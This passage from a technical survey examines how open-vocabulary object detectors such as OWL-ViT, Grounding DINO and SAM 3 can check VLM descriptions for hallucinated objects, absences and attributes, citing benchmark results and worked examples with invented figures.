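Grounding DINO, the detector used in Woodpecker and UNIHD, has the largest gaps, at 23 points on COCO and 30 on LVIS. OWLv2 varies by about 5 points on either dataset. No wording is best for every detector. On LVIS, changing the prompt from the bare name to "a photo of a ..." lowered Grounding DINO's average from 62.3 to 35.5 but raised OWL-ViT's from 39.5 to 43.9.

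In one of Thakur and Singhal's examples, OWL-ViT drew the same box around a person beside a food truck for two queries, but scored it 0.199 for "person" and 0.087 for "human". With a threshold of 0.10, a verifier would accept the claim if it said "person" and reject it if it said "human".

The gaps in the table are somewhat inflated, because the difference between the best and worst results grows with the number of wordings. With only two randomly chosen wordings per type, the COCO gap was 9.5 points for Grounding DINO, 7.7 for OWL-ViT and 1.9 for OWLv2.

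The raters' approval of the wordings is also weak evidence that they are equivalent. Two people rated each wording for equivalence and agreed 70.6% of the time, no more than expected by chance given how often each chose each answer. Counting only the wordings that both independently accepted shrinks OWL-ViT's COCO gap from 19.8 to 7.7 points, but Grounding DINO's only from 23.4 to 22.4. Grounding DINO's sensitivity to wording is therefore better supported than OWL-ViT's.

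Running several wordings and combining the results sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. Thakur and Singhal tried four ways of combining them, including one that favours boxes supported by many wordings. That method raised OWL-ViT on COCO from 62.6 for the average wording to 67.0, but lowered OWLv2 on LVIS from 71.6 to 69.2. For Grounding DINO on COCO, the best combination reached 79.9, while the bare object name alone reached 83.3. Woodpecker queries its detector with a single noun, which probably works better than a set of paraphrases would.

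### Agreement between four queries

Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification (SSAV), a method by Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026), checks whether an object is in an image by giving the OWL-ViT detector different wordings for it. Its premise is that if the object is really there, the wordings should all score well and match the same place in the image. A chance match is more likely to depend on one wording. Neither the detector nor the VLM needs further training.

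For a claim about an object, SSAV runs four separate queries. For a bicycle, they are "bicycle", "a photo of bicycle", "an image containing bicycle" and "bicycle in the scene". It then calculates a score as follows:

1. The semantic evidence is the average of the highest score from each query.
2. SSAV takes the top box from each query and links any two boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5. The links form a graph, and SSAV keeps the largest connected group of boxes.
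3. Persistence is the share of the four queries whose top box is in that group.
4. Overlap is the average IoU between the boxes in the group. If the group has only one box, SSAV sets overlap to 0.25.
5. Dominance measures how far each top box outscores the same query's second-best box, averaged over the group. It is 0.5 if the two are tied and approaches 1 if the top box is far ahead.
6. The spatial evidence is persistence × overlap × dominance.
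7. The final score is the geometric mean of the two kinds of evidence, √(semantic × spatial).

A geometric mean stays low if either factor is low, so a high score cannot make up for boxes scattered across the photo. The table shows the calculation for two claims about the street photo, which contains a man but no bicycle. All the input values are invented.

| | "There is a bicycle" | "There is a man" |
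|---|---|---|
| Top scores of the four queries | 0.70, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.38, 0.37 |
| Semantic evidence | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Where the top boxes are | Four separate places | All on the man |
| Persistence | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Overlap | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Dominance | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Spatial evidence | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| Final score | 0.11 | 0.54 |

A verifier that queries the detector with only the bare noun and uses a threshold of 0.5 would accept the bicycle at 0.70 and reject the man at 0.45. SSAV rejects the bicycle and accepts the man. The bicycle's one high score may come from a litter bin that resembles a bicycle under that wording, and the detector does not pick out the bin for any other query.

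Having two dogs in the image can lower the score for "There is a dog", even though the claim is true. The second dog may score almost as high as the first, which pushes dominance down towards 0.5. If two wordings lead the detector to one dog and two lead it to the other, persistence also falls to 0.5, although every box is correct. With the man's other values and a dominance of 0.52, the final score would be 0.31. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that repeated, small or partly hidden objects can weaken the spatial evidence in this way.

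For a yes/no question, SSAV raises or lowers the VLM's preference for "yes" over "no" by an amount that depends on the final score. For a description, it deletes the phrase for any object whose final score is below a threshold.

Ren and colleagues tested SSAV on three VLMs from 2023. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are below, with POPE scores averaged over questions about images from COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA.

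| Measure (%) | Without SSAV | With SSAV |
|---|---|---|
| POPE accuracy, random negatives | 90.33 | 88.54 |
| POPE accuracy, popular negatives | 84.76 | 86.57 |
| POPE accuracy, adversarial negatives | 79.91 | 83.08 |
| CHAIR sentence rate | 49.40 | 32.80 |
| CHAIR instance rate | 13.82 | 8.22 |

Accuracy rose by 1.81 points with popular negatives and 3.17 with adversarial ones, but fell by 1.79 with random ones. LLaVA makes few mistakes on random negatives, so the additional real objects missed outnumbered the mistakes corrected. F1 hardly moved with popular negatives (85.62 to 85.66), so more real objects were missed there too.

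The reduction in hallucinated objects in descriptions is much larger, but part of it comes simply from deleting objects. When Ren and colleagues deleted the same number of objects at random, the sentence-level hallucination rate still fell 6 points, from 49.40% to 43.40%, compared with 16.6 points for SSAV.

SSAV must also have deleted real objects. It rejected 464 object claims from 500 descriptions, which contained only 373 hallucinated claims and 38 that were too ambiguous to label. Even if it rejected all of those, the other 53 rejected claims described real objects. The true number must be higher, because some hallucinated objects remained in the filtered descriptions. Ren and colleagues report that these descriptions still covered 75.69% of the real objects in the photos, but they give no figure for the originals, so the loss of coverage is unknown.

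This trade would be less favourable with a newer VLM. About a quarter of LLaVA's object claims in this test were hallucinated. If only 6% were, the same threshold would remove far fewer hallucinations but about the same number of real objects.

The ablations, which test parts of the method separately, show how much of the gain comes from agreement. They use GQA images with adversarial negatives for POPE:

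| Version | POPE accuracy | CHAIR sentence rate | CHAIR instance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA alone | 77.73 | 49.40 | 13.82 |
| One query, score only | 80.20 | not tested | not tested |
| Four queries, semantic evidence only | 80.47 | 33.00 | 8.82 |
| Four queries, spatial evidence only | 81.23 | 32.80 | 8.84 |
| Full SSAV | 81.97 | 32.80 | 8.22 |

A single query with no agreement test gives 2.47 of the 4.24 points gained on POPE. Averaging the scores from four wordings adds only 0.27, less than the spatial evidence adds. For descriptions, the averaged scores alone do nearly as well as full SSAV, but without a single-query result, it is unclear whether the four wordings were needed.

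Ren and colleagues also measured how well the spatial evidence alone separates true claims from false ones. They used ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 50% is chance. On adversarial POPE questions, the spatial evidence reached 63.32%. When they shuffled it between claims, the result fell to 50.43%. The spatial evidence therefore carries a little information about the individual image.

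### Whether the four queries are independent

If four independent tests each had a 10% chance of accepting an absent object, all four would accept it 0.01% of the time. If the tests always made the same mistakes, all four would accept it 10% of the time. SSAV's four queries are probably much closer to the second case.

OWL-ViT predicts its boxes before the query has any effect, so changing the wording can only change which of the existing boxes scores highest. All four SSAV queries contain the same noun, so their text vectors are presumably similar. If the image encoder gives a litter bin a vector very close to the one for "bicycle", the bin will probably also score well for "a photo of bicycle" in the same box, and SSAV would then count one mistake as four agreeing results.

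Ren and colleagues' test results fit this explanation. Raising the IoU needed to link two boxes from 0.3 to 0.7 changed the ROC-AUC for claims in descriptions by less than a tenth of a point, as expected if the top boxes were usually either the same box or far apart.

When Thakur and Singhal tested OWL-ViT on LVIS, two wordings for the same object gave the same result (found or not found) 98.6% of the time, but the detector found only 71.5% of the objects. Much of the agreement therefore came from the detector missing the same object under both wordings.

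Errors on absent objects cluster as well. In a small test on 100 COCO images, Thakur and Singhal queried OWL-ViT for objects that were not there, using about six wordings for each. Of these queries, 3.6% returned a box scoring above 0.10. The wordings gave conflicting results for 176 of the 2,799 combinations of image and absent object, whereas independent errors would have produced conflicts in more than 500.

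Agreement across different wordings can filter out errors that depend on the wording, but it does little to catch errors in how the detector processes the image. Agreement might be slightly stronger evidence with Grounding DINO, because the wording can change the boxes, but every result still depends on the same image encoder. Agreement between two different detectors would be a stronger test, if they don't tend to make the same mistakes.

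## Absent objects and missed objects

The VLM's description of the street photo contains the false claim "A bicycle leans against the wall" and the true claim "There are no cars in the street." A detector that works correctly returns no boxes for "bicycle", which counts against the first claim, and none for "car", which supports the second.

An empty result also doesn't prove that the object is absent. The detector may miss a real bicycle because it is only a few pixels wide, because it is mostly hidden behind a pillar, or because the claim calls it a "velocipede", a word the detector may never have learned. A program that treats an empty result as proof of absence will then delete a true statement.

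### Reasons for an empty result

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, used the detector OWLv2 to certify that objects were absent, then checked a sample by hand. They wanted photos in which a VLM reports an object that is not there, for 380 types of object. They searched a huge web collection for scenes likely to mislead the VLM, such as bare mountainsides for "ptarmigan", a mountain bird. A program kept a photo if it met both of two conditions: the VLM answered "yes" when asked whether it could see the object, and none of OWLv2's boxes for the object scored above 0.1.

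For the check, they looked at 10 random photos for each of the 380 types, all collected with the VLM PaliGemma. The object was there after all in 5.2% of the photos, and 7.8% were ambiguous, for example because a close-up of a flat surface might or might not show a coffee table. The other 87% clearly did not contain the object. Most of the detector's mistakes came from a few object types:

| Reason for the miss | Example |
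|---|---|
| The object is tiny | Mountain bikes that are hard to spot |
| The detector fails on a visible object | Pots and taps in plain view |
| The word has a wider meaning than the detector gives it | Trucks and vans, with the query "car" |
| The object looks unusual | Plush and cartoon mice, coloured eggs |

The disagreement over trucks and vans is partly about words, since many people would not call a truck a car either. But a VLM and a detector can disagree in this way about an object that both have found.

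The low threshold suited DASH's purpose. If OWLv2 reports an object that isn't there, DASH only loses a usable photo, but if it misses a real object, a photo containing that object enters the collection. For a verifier of descriptions, a false positive is more serious because it lets a hallucination through. Lowering the threshold makes an empty result stronger evidence that an object is absent, but the detector then returns empty results for fewer hallucinated objects.

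The 87% does not apply to VLM descriptions. Augustin and colleagues searched for scenes likely to lack the object, so absence was probable before OWLv2 ran. In an ordinary description, most objects mentioned are in the image.

### What a detection and an empty result are worth

In this example with invented figures, a VLM mentions 1,000 objects, of which 80% are real. The detector finds 85% of the real objects and returns a box for 10% of the absent ones.

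| | Object present | Object absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector returns a box | 680 | 20 | 700 |
| Detector returns nothing | 120 | 180 | 300 |

The object is present in 680 of 700 detections (97%), but absent in only 180 of 300 empty results (60%). The detector is about equally reliable on present and absent objects. The percentages differ because there are four times as many present objects as absent ones, so even a modest miss rate produces many empty results for objects that are there.

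The calculation is simpler with odds. An empty result is six times as likely for an absent object as for a real one (90% against 15%), so it multiplies the odds of absence by six. In the example, the odds rise from 1 to 4 before the check to 6 to 4 after it, which is 60%. If the VLM hallucinates less, the multiplier stays the same but the starting odds are lower:

| Share of mentions hallucinated | A detection is right | An empty result is right | Real objects deleted per hallucination removed |
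|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.1% | 60.0% | 0.7 |
| 6% | 99.3% | 27.7% | 2.6 |
| 2% | 99.8% | 10.9% | 8.2 |

The middle row is close to what Hsu and colleagues measured for the best of the newer VLMs on COCO photos. A program that deleted every undetected object from such a model's descriptions would remove 54 of the 60 hallucinations in 1,000 mentions, but also 141 mentions of real objects. A correction method that helped the VLMs of 2023 could therefore make a strong current model's descriptions worse, even with the same detector.

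If 6% of mentions are hallucinated and the detector returns boxes for 10% of absent objects, it can miss no more than 5.7% of real objects for an empty result to be right at least half the time. Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point, because it can also raise false positives. If it cut misses to 5% but raised false positives to 30%, an empty result would be right 47% of the time, and the detector would catch only 42 of the 60 hallucinations in 1,000 mentions, instead of 54.

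With a strong VLM, it makes more sense to treat an empty result as a reason to check again. In the 6% case, the detector returns nothing for 195 of the 1,000 mentions, and these include 90% of the hallucinations. A slower verifier, such as a second detector or a model judge, has to check only about a fifth of the mentions. If that verifier is also unsure, the program can leave the text unchanged or mark the object as uncertain.

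The example assumes that the detector's error rates do not change as the VLM improves, which is probably too optimistic. A better VLM may mention more small and unusual objects, which the detector is more likely to miss. The VLM's remaining hallucinations may also be the plausible ones, for which the detector is more likely to return a false box.

A VLM that rarely hallucinates on COCO photos may do so much more often on other images. Augustin and colleagues built a benchmark, DASH-B, from 1,341 photos that had misled two VLMs and that two people had confirmed did not show the object. Another VLM, LLaVA-OneVision, correctly answered "no" for 95.8% of the absent objects in POPE but only 60.1% of those in DASH-B. GPT-4o-mini, the best of the four models in their main comparison, reached 76.7% on DASH-B. Because these photos are deliberately hard, the results don't give an ordinary error rate,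 but they suggest that the value of an empty result depends on the images as well as the VLM. The results also can't establish that OWLv2 is better than a VLM at recognising absence, because DASH-B includes only photos in which OWLv2 had not detected the object.

### Why detectors find objects that are not there

Some detectors would have a higher false positive rate than the 10% in the example. One cause is training data in which most phrases name something in the image. A detector trained on such data learns where each phrase fits best but gets little practice in deciding that a phrase fits nowhere.

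The way detectors score boxes can add to the problem. Many compare each region with the phrases in the query and keep the best match. If the only phrase is "bicycle", a litter bin can't match anything else, and only the score threshold can stop the detector from labelling it a bicycle. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, call this a closed-set assumption, because it treats everything in the image as one of the queried types.

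The image itself can also mislead a detector. Some objects look alike, such as a dugong and a bear. Context can make a detector more likely to mistake an ambiguous shape for an object, such as a dark blur beside a keyboard for a computer mouse. Background texture can also resemble part of an object. For example, railings can look like the spokes of a wheel.

Miller and colleagues tested seven early open-vocabulary detectors for errors on absent objects. (The "vision-language models" in their title are detectors and image classifiers that take text queries, not VLMs that answer in text.) They ran each detector on 4,952 COCO photos and queried each photo only for COCO categories it did not contain, so every box was an error if the COCO labels were right.

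With no score threshold, the detectors each returned between about 113,000 and 1.49 million false boxes. These totals mean little by themselves, because two of the detectors returned an average of exactly 300 boxes per photo and two others exactly 100, presumably the most they can return. Whether the scores separate the false boxes from correct ones matters more.

Miller and colleagues combined the false boxes with the correct boxes from a normal test of the same detector. With a threshold low enough to keep 95% of the correct boxes, only 5.9% to 21.9% of the boxes kept were correct, depending on the detector. With a threshold high enough that 95% of the boxes kept were correct, even the best detector kept only 48.5% of its correct boxes.

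This test is harsher than checking a description because it queries each photo for most of the 80 COCO object types, while a verifier queries only the few objects that the response mentions. The percentages therefore don't measure how often a single absent object would pass a check. They do show that, for each of these detectors, any threshold that removed most false boxes also removed many correct ones.

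A possible remedy is to add decoy queries, which can attract image regions that match none of the real queries. Miller and colleagues tried random strings of letters and random vectors as decoys. With 100 random strings, false boxes from the detector OV-DETR fell from about 1.49 million to 239,000, while its average precision on the normal test fell only from 43.0 to 40.1. The same remedy made the scores of another detector, ViLD, worse at separating correct boxes from false ones. With 100 random vectors, a third detector, Detic, returned no false boxes, but its correct boxes fell from 14,670 to 371.

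Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *From COCO to COCO-FP*, focused on objects that resemble the 80 COCO types but aren't among them. They selected 3,772 photos in 50 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. To choose the photos, they ran Co-DETR, a strong COCO-trained detector, on a set of candidates, kept those with at least one box scoring above 0.3, and then checked by hand that no COCO object was present. Koalas, sea lions and dugongs all led to false detections of bears, and the final set kept the dugongs because they caused the most.

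Liu and colleagues added these photos to the 5,000 COCO validation photos and tested other detectors on the combined set. The table gives AP50 for detectors of both kinds. The last two detectors listed were not trained on COCO.

| Detector | COCO alone | With the lookalike photos |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv9-E (fixed list of objects) | 72.8 | 65.7 |
| YOLO-World-X (open-vocabulary) | 62.6 | 57.4 |
| Grounding DINO (Tiny, open-vocabulary) | 64.4 | 60.3 |

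All three scores fell on photos drawn from Co-DETR's mistakes, so the detectors share some errors with Co-DETR. A verifier that relies on agreement between two detectors can therefore miss errors that both make. The size of the drop does not show how common such errors are, because the set contains only photos on which Co-DETR failed.

Average precision also doesn't reflect every false box, since a false box lowers it only if it ranks above a correct one. YOLOv9-E's average precision over a range of overlaps was 55.6 on COCO alone and 50.2 when Liu and colleagues included all the false boxes from the added photos. When they counted only the false boxes with confidence scores of 0.3 or less, it was 54.5, so most of the drop came from boxes that a verifier would accept at a moderate threshold.

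Naming the lookalikes barely helped the open-vocabulary detectors. Adding the 50 category names to the queries raised YOLO-World-X from 57.4 to 58.1 but left Grounding DINO almost unchanged, at 60.2. Grounding DINO's score on COCO alone fell from 64.4 to 61.4. Even a verifier that can predict likely confusions therefore can't count on listing them to solve the problem.

### Deciding whether before deciding where

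SAM 3's design addresses the problem with a presence output, which estimates whether the named object is anywhere in the image. Recognising a small dark shape as a computer mouse may require context from the whole desk, while placing a box accurately requires detail from the shape itself. Carion and colleagues argue that using every candidate for both tasks makes it worse at finding locations, so they gave recognition to a separate part of the model.

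The two parts also learn from different examples. The presence output learns from every training phrase, each labeled "present" or "absent". The candidates learn to score matches only from phrases whose object is in the image. Their only task is to rank the right regions highest.

Carion and colleagues used hard negatives that named an object absent from the image but had led an earlier version of SAM 3 to mark something anyway. Adding 30 of these per image raised the Matthews correlation from 0.44 to 0.68, with the first five accounting for 0.18 of the 0.24 increase.

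Their benchmark, SA-Co/Gold, also contains hard negatives. The table gives the same measure of presence decisions for several systems and for people.

| System | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (Tiny) | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 |
| DINO-X | 0.38 |
| OWLv2 | 0.46 |
| SAM 3 | 0.82 |
| People | 0.94 |

As a rough guide, if half the phrases named absent objects and a system made both kinds of error equally often, 0.82 would mean a 9% error rate and 0.46 a 27% error rate. Grounding DINO's low score is especially relevant to systems such as Woodpecker, which depend on it to detect when an object is absent. It scored low even when given 30 phrases at once, which Carion and colleagues did because the detector performed much worse with one phrase at a time. This fits the explanation that a single phrase has no others to compete with, although they did not test the cause.

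Gemini's score does not measure how well a VLM answers a plain question about presence, because Gemini had to produce masks and boxes for each phrase, and any mask where there should have been none counted as a false positive. A VLM trained to judge presence did better than SAM 3. Carion and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.2 on people's judgements of whether an image contained unmarked examples of an object. When its presence estimate replaced SAM 3's, the correlation rose from 0.82 to 0.86.

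SAM 3's lead over the other detectors probably comes more from its training data than from the presence output. In a smaller experiment, a lighter version trained only on existing datasets with added hard negatives scored 0.46, the same as OWLv2. Adding SAM 3's own high-quality data raised the score to 0.71. The benchmark was made by much the same process as this data, which gives SAM 3 an advantage over other detectors. On a second set of ten image collections, SAM 3 averaged 0.76, with 0.66 on museum art and 0.62 on Ego4D, a collection of first-person video.

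SAM 3 also has trouble with specialised terms, such as aircraft types and medical vocabulary, and with unusual material such as thermal images. It takes short noun phrases with at most one or two attributes, such as "bicycle", rather than longer descriptions such as "the bicycle that the man left against the wall".

### Checking that something is absent

For absence claims, an empty result is more reliable than a detection, the reverse of the pattern for presence claims. Suppose a VLM makes 2,000 absence claims, 95% of them true, and the detector has the same error rates as before (these figures are also invented). The detector returns nothing for 1,710 of the 1,900 absent objects and 15 of the 100 present ones, so an empty result is right 99% of the time. It returns a box for 190 of the absent objects and 85 of the present ones, so a detection correctly exposes a false claim only 31% of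 the time.

A program should therefore not change "There are no cars in the street" to "There is a car in the street" just because a detector returned one box. A box is easier to follow up than an empty result, though, because it gives a second verifier a specific part of the image to check.

A correct box doesn't always contradict a claim that something is absent, either. If a VLM says there is no car in the street, the detector may have boxed a car in a showroom window or on a poster. If it says the man isn't wearing a hat, a hat on somebody else's head doesn't make the claim false. The verifier has to preserve the scope of the negation as well as reverse the rule for an empty result.

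Broad absence claims are harder to verify because they need more queries. "There is no food on the table" might require separate searches for bread, fruit, cake and so on. If each of ten queries had an independent 10% chance of a false positive, the detector would return at least one false box 65% of the time.

In *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory*, Paul, Butani and Martinson (2026) found that searching many images has the same effect. In their task, a user asks where an object is in an apartment that a robot has already photographed, and the system must return a suitable photo or report that the object is not there. They tested this on eight apartments from ScanNet, a dataset of indoor scenes, with 100 queries per apartment. The object was absent in 30% of the queries.

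Their system first retrieves five promising photos by comparing the query with either the photos themselves or captions that a VLM, Gemma 3, wrote beforehand. It then chooses one or rejects all five. The table shows four versions of the system. Recall is the share of queries for present objects that led to a correct photo.

| How the system decides | False positives on absent objects | Recall |
|---|---|---|
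| Gemma 3 reads the captions of five photos | 91.5% | 76.8% |
| SAM 3 checks the five photos | 7.5% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 reads the captions and SAM 3's scores | 22.5% | 78.3% |
| SAM 3 checks every photo in the apartment | 32.4% | 72.5% |

The first three versions retrieve photos by caption. Without SAM 3, the system reported a match for nearly every absent object. Gemma 3 could infer from a caption about a sink and a bottle of cleaner that there was probably also dish soap. It received only text at this stage, so the result doesn't show how well a VLM would do if given the photos.

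SAM 3 alone cut false positives to about 8% but missed more real objects. When Gemma 3 could overrule SAM 3, recall rose by 14.5 points and false positives by 15. Which version is better depends on how often the user asks for absent objects and whether a wasted trip is worse than a failed search.

Running SAM 3 on every photo was less reliable than running it on five. Each apartment had between 100 and 1,000 photos, and one false detection was enough to produce a wrong answer. Cutting a large image into many overlapping tiles to find small objects would involve the same tradeoff, since every tile adds a chance of a false positive.

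SAM 3 did worse with descriptive queries such as "blue cup" or "backpack by the couch" than with short ones such as "microwave". When SAM 3 alone made the choice, recall was 17 points lower for descriptive queries with caption retrieval and 19 points lower with image retrieval. Recall was similar for both kinds of query in the versions where Gemma 3 made the final choice. For the claim "There is a backpack by the couch", a verifier should therefore query "backpack" and "couch" separately and use another check for their positions.

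Paul and colleagues also tried the system on a real robot in a university building. With caption retrieval and SAM 3, it gave one false positive in 15 queries for absent objects. That agrees with the apartment results, but 15 queries are too few to estimate the false-positive rate.

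## Attributes and counts

A box for "jacket" supports only part of the claim "The man's jacket is red". Querying "red jacket" does not reliably check the color, because many open-vocabulary detectors will also return a blue jacket for that query. A program can count objects by adding up the boxes, but the total depends on the detection threshold far more than a verdict on existence does.

### Why "red car" can match any car

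Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DSAA*, ran Grounding DINO on a photo of a black dog. It found the dog with the queries "black dog" and "black object". It also boxed the dog with high confidence for "green dog", but not for "green object". The detector can therefore distinguish green from black, but the colour loses its effect next to a specific noun.

Part of the cause is how the detector represents text. Jiang and colleagues measured the cosine distance between the vectors for prompts with different attributes. A distance of 0 means the vectors point the same way. The average distance was 0.230 with neutral nouns such as "object" but only 0.135 with specific ones such as "dog" or "chair".

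The scoring method can make this worse. Grounding DINO scores each region against separate words, and, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SL-Ground*, a program then combines these into a score for the phrase, for example by taking the maximum or the average. With invented scores for the query "red car":

| Region | "red" | "car" | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
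| Blue car | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

With the maximum, the two cars tie. With the average, the blue car scores lower but still passes a threshold of 0.35.

This can't be the whole explanation, because OWL-ViT reduces the query to a single vector and also confuses attributes. Training probably contributes. If few training photos include a blue car as a wrong answer for "red car", the detector can usually find the right region from the noun alone.

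A modifier can also have too much influence. *GUIDED* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a detector given "a dog with a head" boxed only the head. Unlike "green", "head" names something the detector can find by itself. Given "man in a red jacket", a detector could ignore "red" and return a man in a blue jacket, or it could box only the jacket.

### The FG-OVD benchmark

*The devil is in the fine-grained details* (Bianchi, Carrara and colleagues, 2023) introduced the FG-OVD benchmark to measure this weakness. The benchmark is based on PACO, a dataset that labels the attributes of objects and their parts. A language model turned the labels into captions such as "A light grey stone bench", and a program replaced attributes in each caption to produce as many as ten wrong ones. The wrong captions have one changed attribute in the hard set, two in the medium set and three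 in the easy set. In the trivial set, they are captions of other objects.

The detector receives the correct caption along with wrong ones, and each box takes the caption with the highest score. A box in the right place with the wrong caption counts as an error. The results below are mean average precision (mAP), which here averages AP over several IoU thresholds. The first four columns use five wrong captions per object and the last four use two, so the two groups are not comparable.

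| Detector | Trivial | Easy | Medium | Hard | Colour | Material | Pattern | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWL-ViT (B/16) | 53.9 | 38.4 | 39.8 | 26.2 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 26.6 | 34.1 |
| OWL-ViT (L/14) | 65.1 | 44.0 | 39.3 | 26.5 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 36.0 | 29.2 |
| OWLv2 (B/16) | 52.9 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 25.3 | 45.1 | 33.5 | 19.2 | 28.5 |
| OWLv2 (L/14) | 63.2 | 42.8 | 41.2 | 25.4 | 53.3 | 36.9 | 23.3 | 12.2 |
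| Detic | 69.7 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 11.5 | 21.5 | 38.8 | 30.1 | 28.0 |
| ViLD | 56.6 | 39.9 | 36.1 | 22.1 | 43.2 | 34.9 | 24.5 | 30.1 |
| Grounding DINO | 62.7 | 30.1 | 27.9 | 16.6 | 41.0 | 30.2 | 31.2 | 25.4 |
| CORA | 35.1 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 25.0 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 27.9 |

Every detector scored at most half as well on the hard set as on the trivial set. Detic fell from first place to last. Bianchi and colleagues attribute this to its training on large collections of images labelled by object type, which made it better at distinguishing types but worse at distinguishing attributes. OWLv2 did no better than OWL-ViT on the hard set, despite its much larger training set.

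Colour was the easiest attribute for five of the eight detectors, perhaps because web captions mention colour more often than pattern or transparency. The transparency results are less certain, since they cover only 409 objects.

FG-OVD uses 29 colours (black, white and nine hues in three shades each), so a wrong caption may only change "red" to "dark red". This makes it stricter than most checks of a description, but it is also more lenient in one way, because the detector only has to rank the right caption above the alternatives. A verifier that queries only "red jacket" gives the detector no alternative, such as "blue jacket", to compare it with.

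### Results from 2025 and 2026

When *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025) repeated the test on several detectors, the OWL models did best overall, and colour and material were again easier than pattern and transparency. Three methods from 2026 then raised the scores considerably, all after training on FG-OVD's own training data:

- GUIDED gives the detector mainly the noun, then compares each box with the full descriptions.
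- DSAA strengthens the attribute words inside the text encoder.
- SL-Ground represents each description as one vector instead of scoring its words separately.

| Detector and method | Trivial | Hard | Colour | Material | Pattern | Transparency | Average of all eight sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 62.5 | 17.0 | 41.4 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 26.2 | 33.5 |
| Grounding DINO, fine-tuned | 73.6 | 16.6 | 42.7 | 29.4 | 29.3 | 28.4 | 34.0 |
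| Grounding DINO with GUIDED | 57.1 | 35.1 | 49.7 | 57.0 | 26.4 | 39.6 | 45.9 |
| Grounding DINO with DSAA | 63.3 | 38.5 | 56.0 | 52.3 | 46.5 | 63.0 | 54.0 |
| SL-Ground, fine-tuned | 71.8 | 53.5 | 61.7 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| LaMI-DETR with GUIDED | 72.6 | 57.5 | 64.8 | 68.5 | 62.0 | 63.4 | 66.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made Grounding DINO better at telling objects apart but no better at single attributes. Using one vector per description was not enough by itself either, since SL-Ground averaged only 18.0 before fine-tuning. SL-Ground seems to need both the new scoring and the training examples.

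Li, Yang and colleagues describe SL-Ground's average of 61.6 as the best among the methods they compared. They include GUIDED on Grounding DINO but leave out its higher result on LaMI-DETR, another open-vocabulary detector.

The gains may not carry over to other kinds of description. *Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Fined-Grained Prompts* (2025) introduced 3F-OVD, a later benchmark that asks detectors to recognise 598 types of vehicle and 121 retail products from long captions. Without training on this benchmark, GUIDED scored 0.0072 out of 100 on vehicles and 0.27 on products, and other detectors scored even lower. Telling one car model from another is much harder than telling red from blue, so these scores don't predict how GUIDED would do on jackets in new photos.

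### Finding the object first

Detectors locate "jacket" more reliably than "red jacket", so a verifier can query the noun and check the colour separately. In GUIDED, Li, Liang and colleagues found that the average score fell from 66.4 to 57.0 when they gave the detector full descriptions instead of nouns. Woodpecker also checks objects and colours separately, and its colour gains came from BLIP-2, not the detector.

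One way to check the attribute is to crop the photo to the box and ask a VQA model or a VLM about the crop. Li, Liang and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.6 whether the crop matched the attributes in a caption and used the probability of "yes" as the score. This reached 51.2 mAP but took about 35 seconds per image. The checking model can still answer about the wrong object, such as the shirt under the jacket. A tight crop also removes evidence outside the box, a weakness that Li, Liang and colleagues acknowledge in GUIDED. The checking model may also repeat the original error, which fits UNIHD's small gain on attributes.

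Another method compares the crop with contrasting texts, such as "a red jacket" and "a blue jacket". CLIP, a model trained to give matching images and texts similar vectors, can do this. In the same experiment, it scored 46.9 mAP in about 0.2 seconds, and a version with an extra layer trained on FG-OVD scored 60.8 mAP.

Without suitable training, CLIP is close to guessing on small differences. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) tested whether models could match a box to its correct caption when ten wrong ones were also offered. CLIP scored 58.5 on trivial captions but 12.0 on hard ones. If these are percentages of correct matches, as the task suggests, random guessing would score about 9. FG-CLIP, trained on labelled boxes, reached 46.1 on the hard captions.

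The comparison also always has a winner. If the texts mention only red, blue and green, a purple jacket will match one of them best. And a verifier should not merge the attribute score with the detection score, as GUIDED does to rank its boxes:

final score = (detection score)^0.6 × (attribute score)^0.4

With invented scores of 0.9 for "jacket" and 0.1 for "red jacket", the combined score is 0.37. A threshold of 0.35 would accept the red jacket even though it failed the attribute check.

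### A white shirt under yellow light

The third option is to measure the colour directly. A segmentation model marks the shirt, and a program takes the typical colour of the pixels inside the mask and finds the nearest colour name. But a pixel records the light that reaches the camera, which depends on the lamp as well as the fabric. In a simple model with invented values:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
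|---|---|---|---|
| Share of light that a white shirt reflects | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Strength of the yellow light | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Colour in the photo (the product) | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

A yellow shirt that reflects 0.90, 0.81 and 0.45 would look exactly the same under white light. The program would call both shirts yellow, even with a perfect mask.

The rest of the photo may show whether the shirt is white or yellow. If a sheet of white paper under the same lamp also measures 0.90, 0.81 and 0.45, dividing the shirt's values by the paper's gives 1, 1 and 1, so the shirt is white too. This works only if the program can establish that the paper is white and that the same light falls on both. Cropping to the shirt removes the paper, so the colour stays ambiguous whether the crop is given to a VQA model or compared with "a white shirt" and "a yellow shirt". Giving a VLM the whole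 photo with the shirt marked is safer. FG-OVD does not separate its colour results by lighting, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

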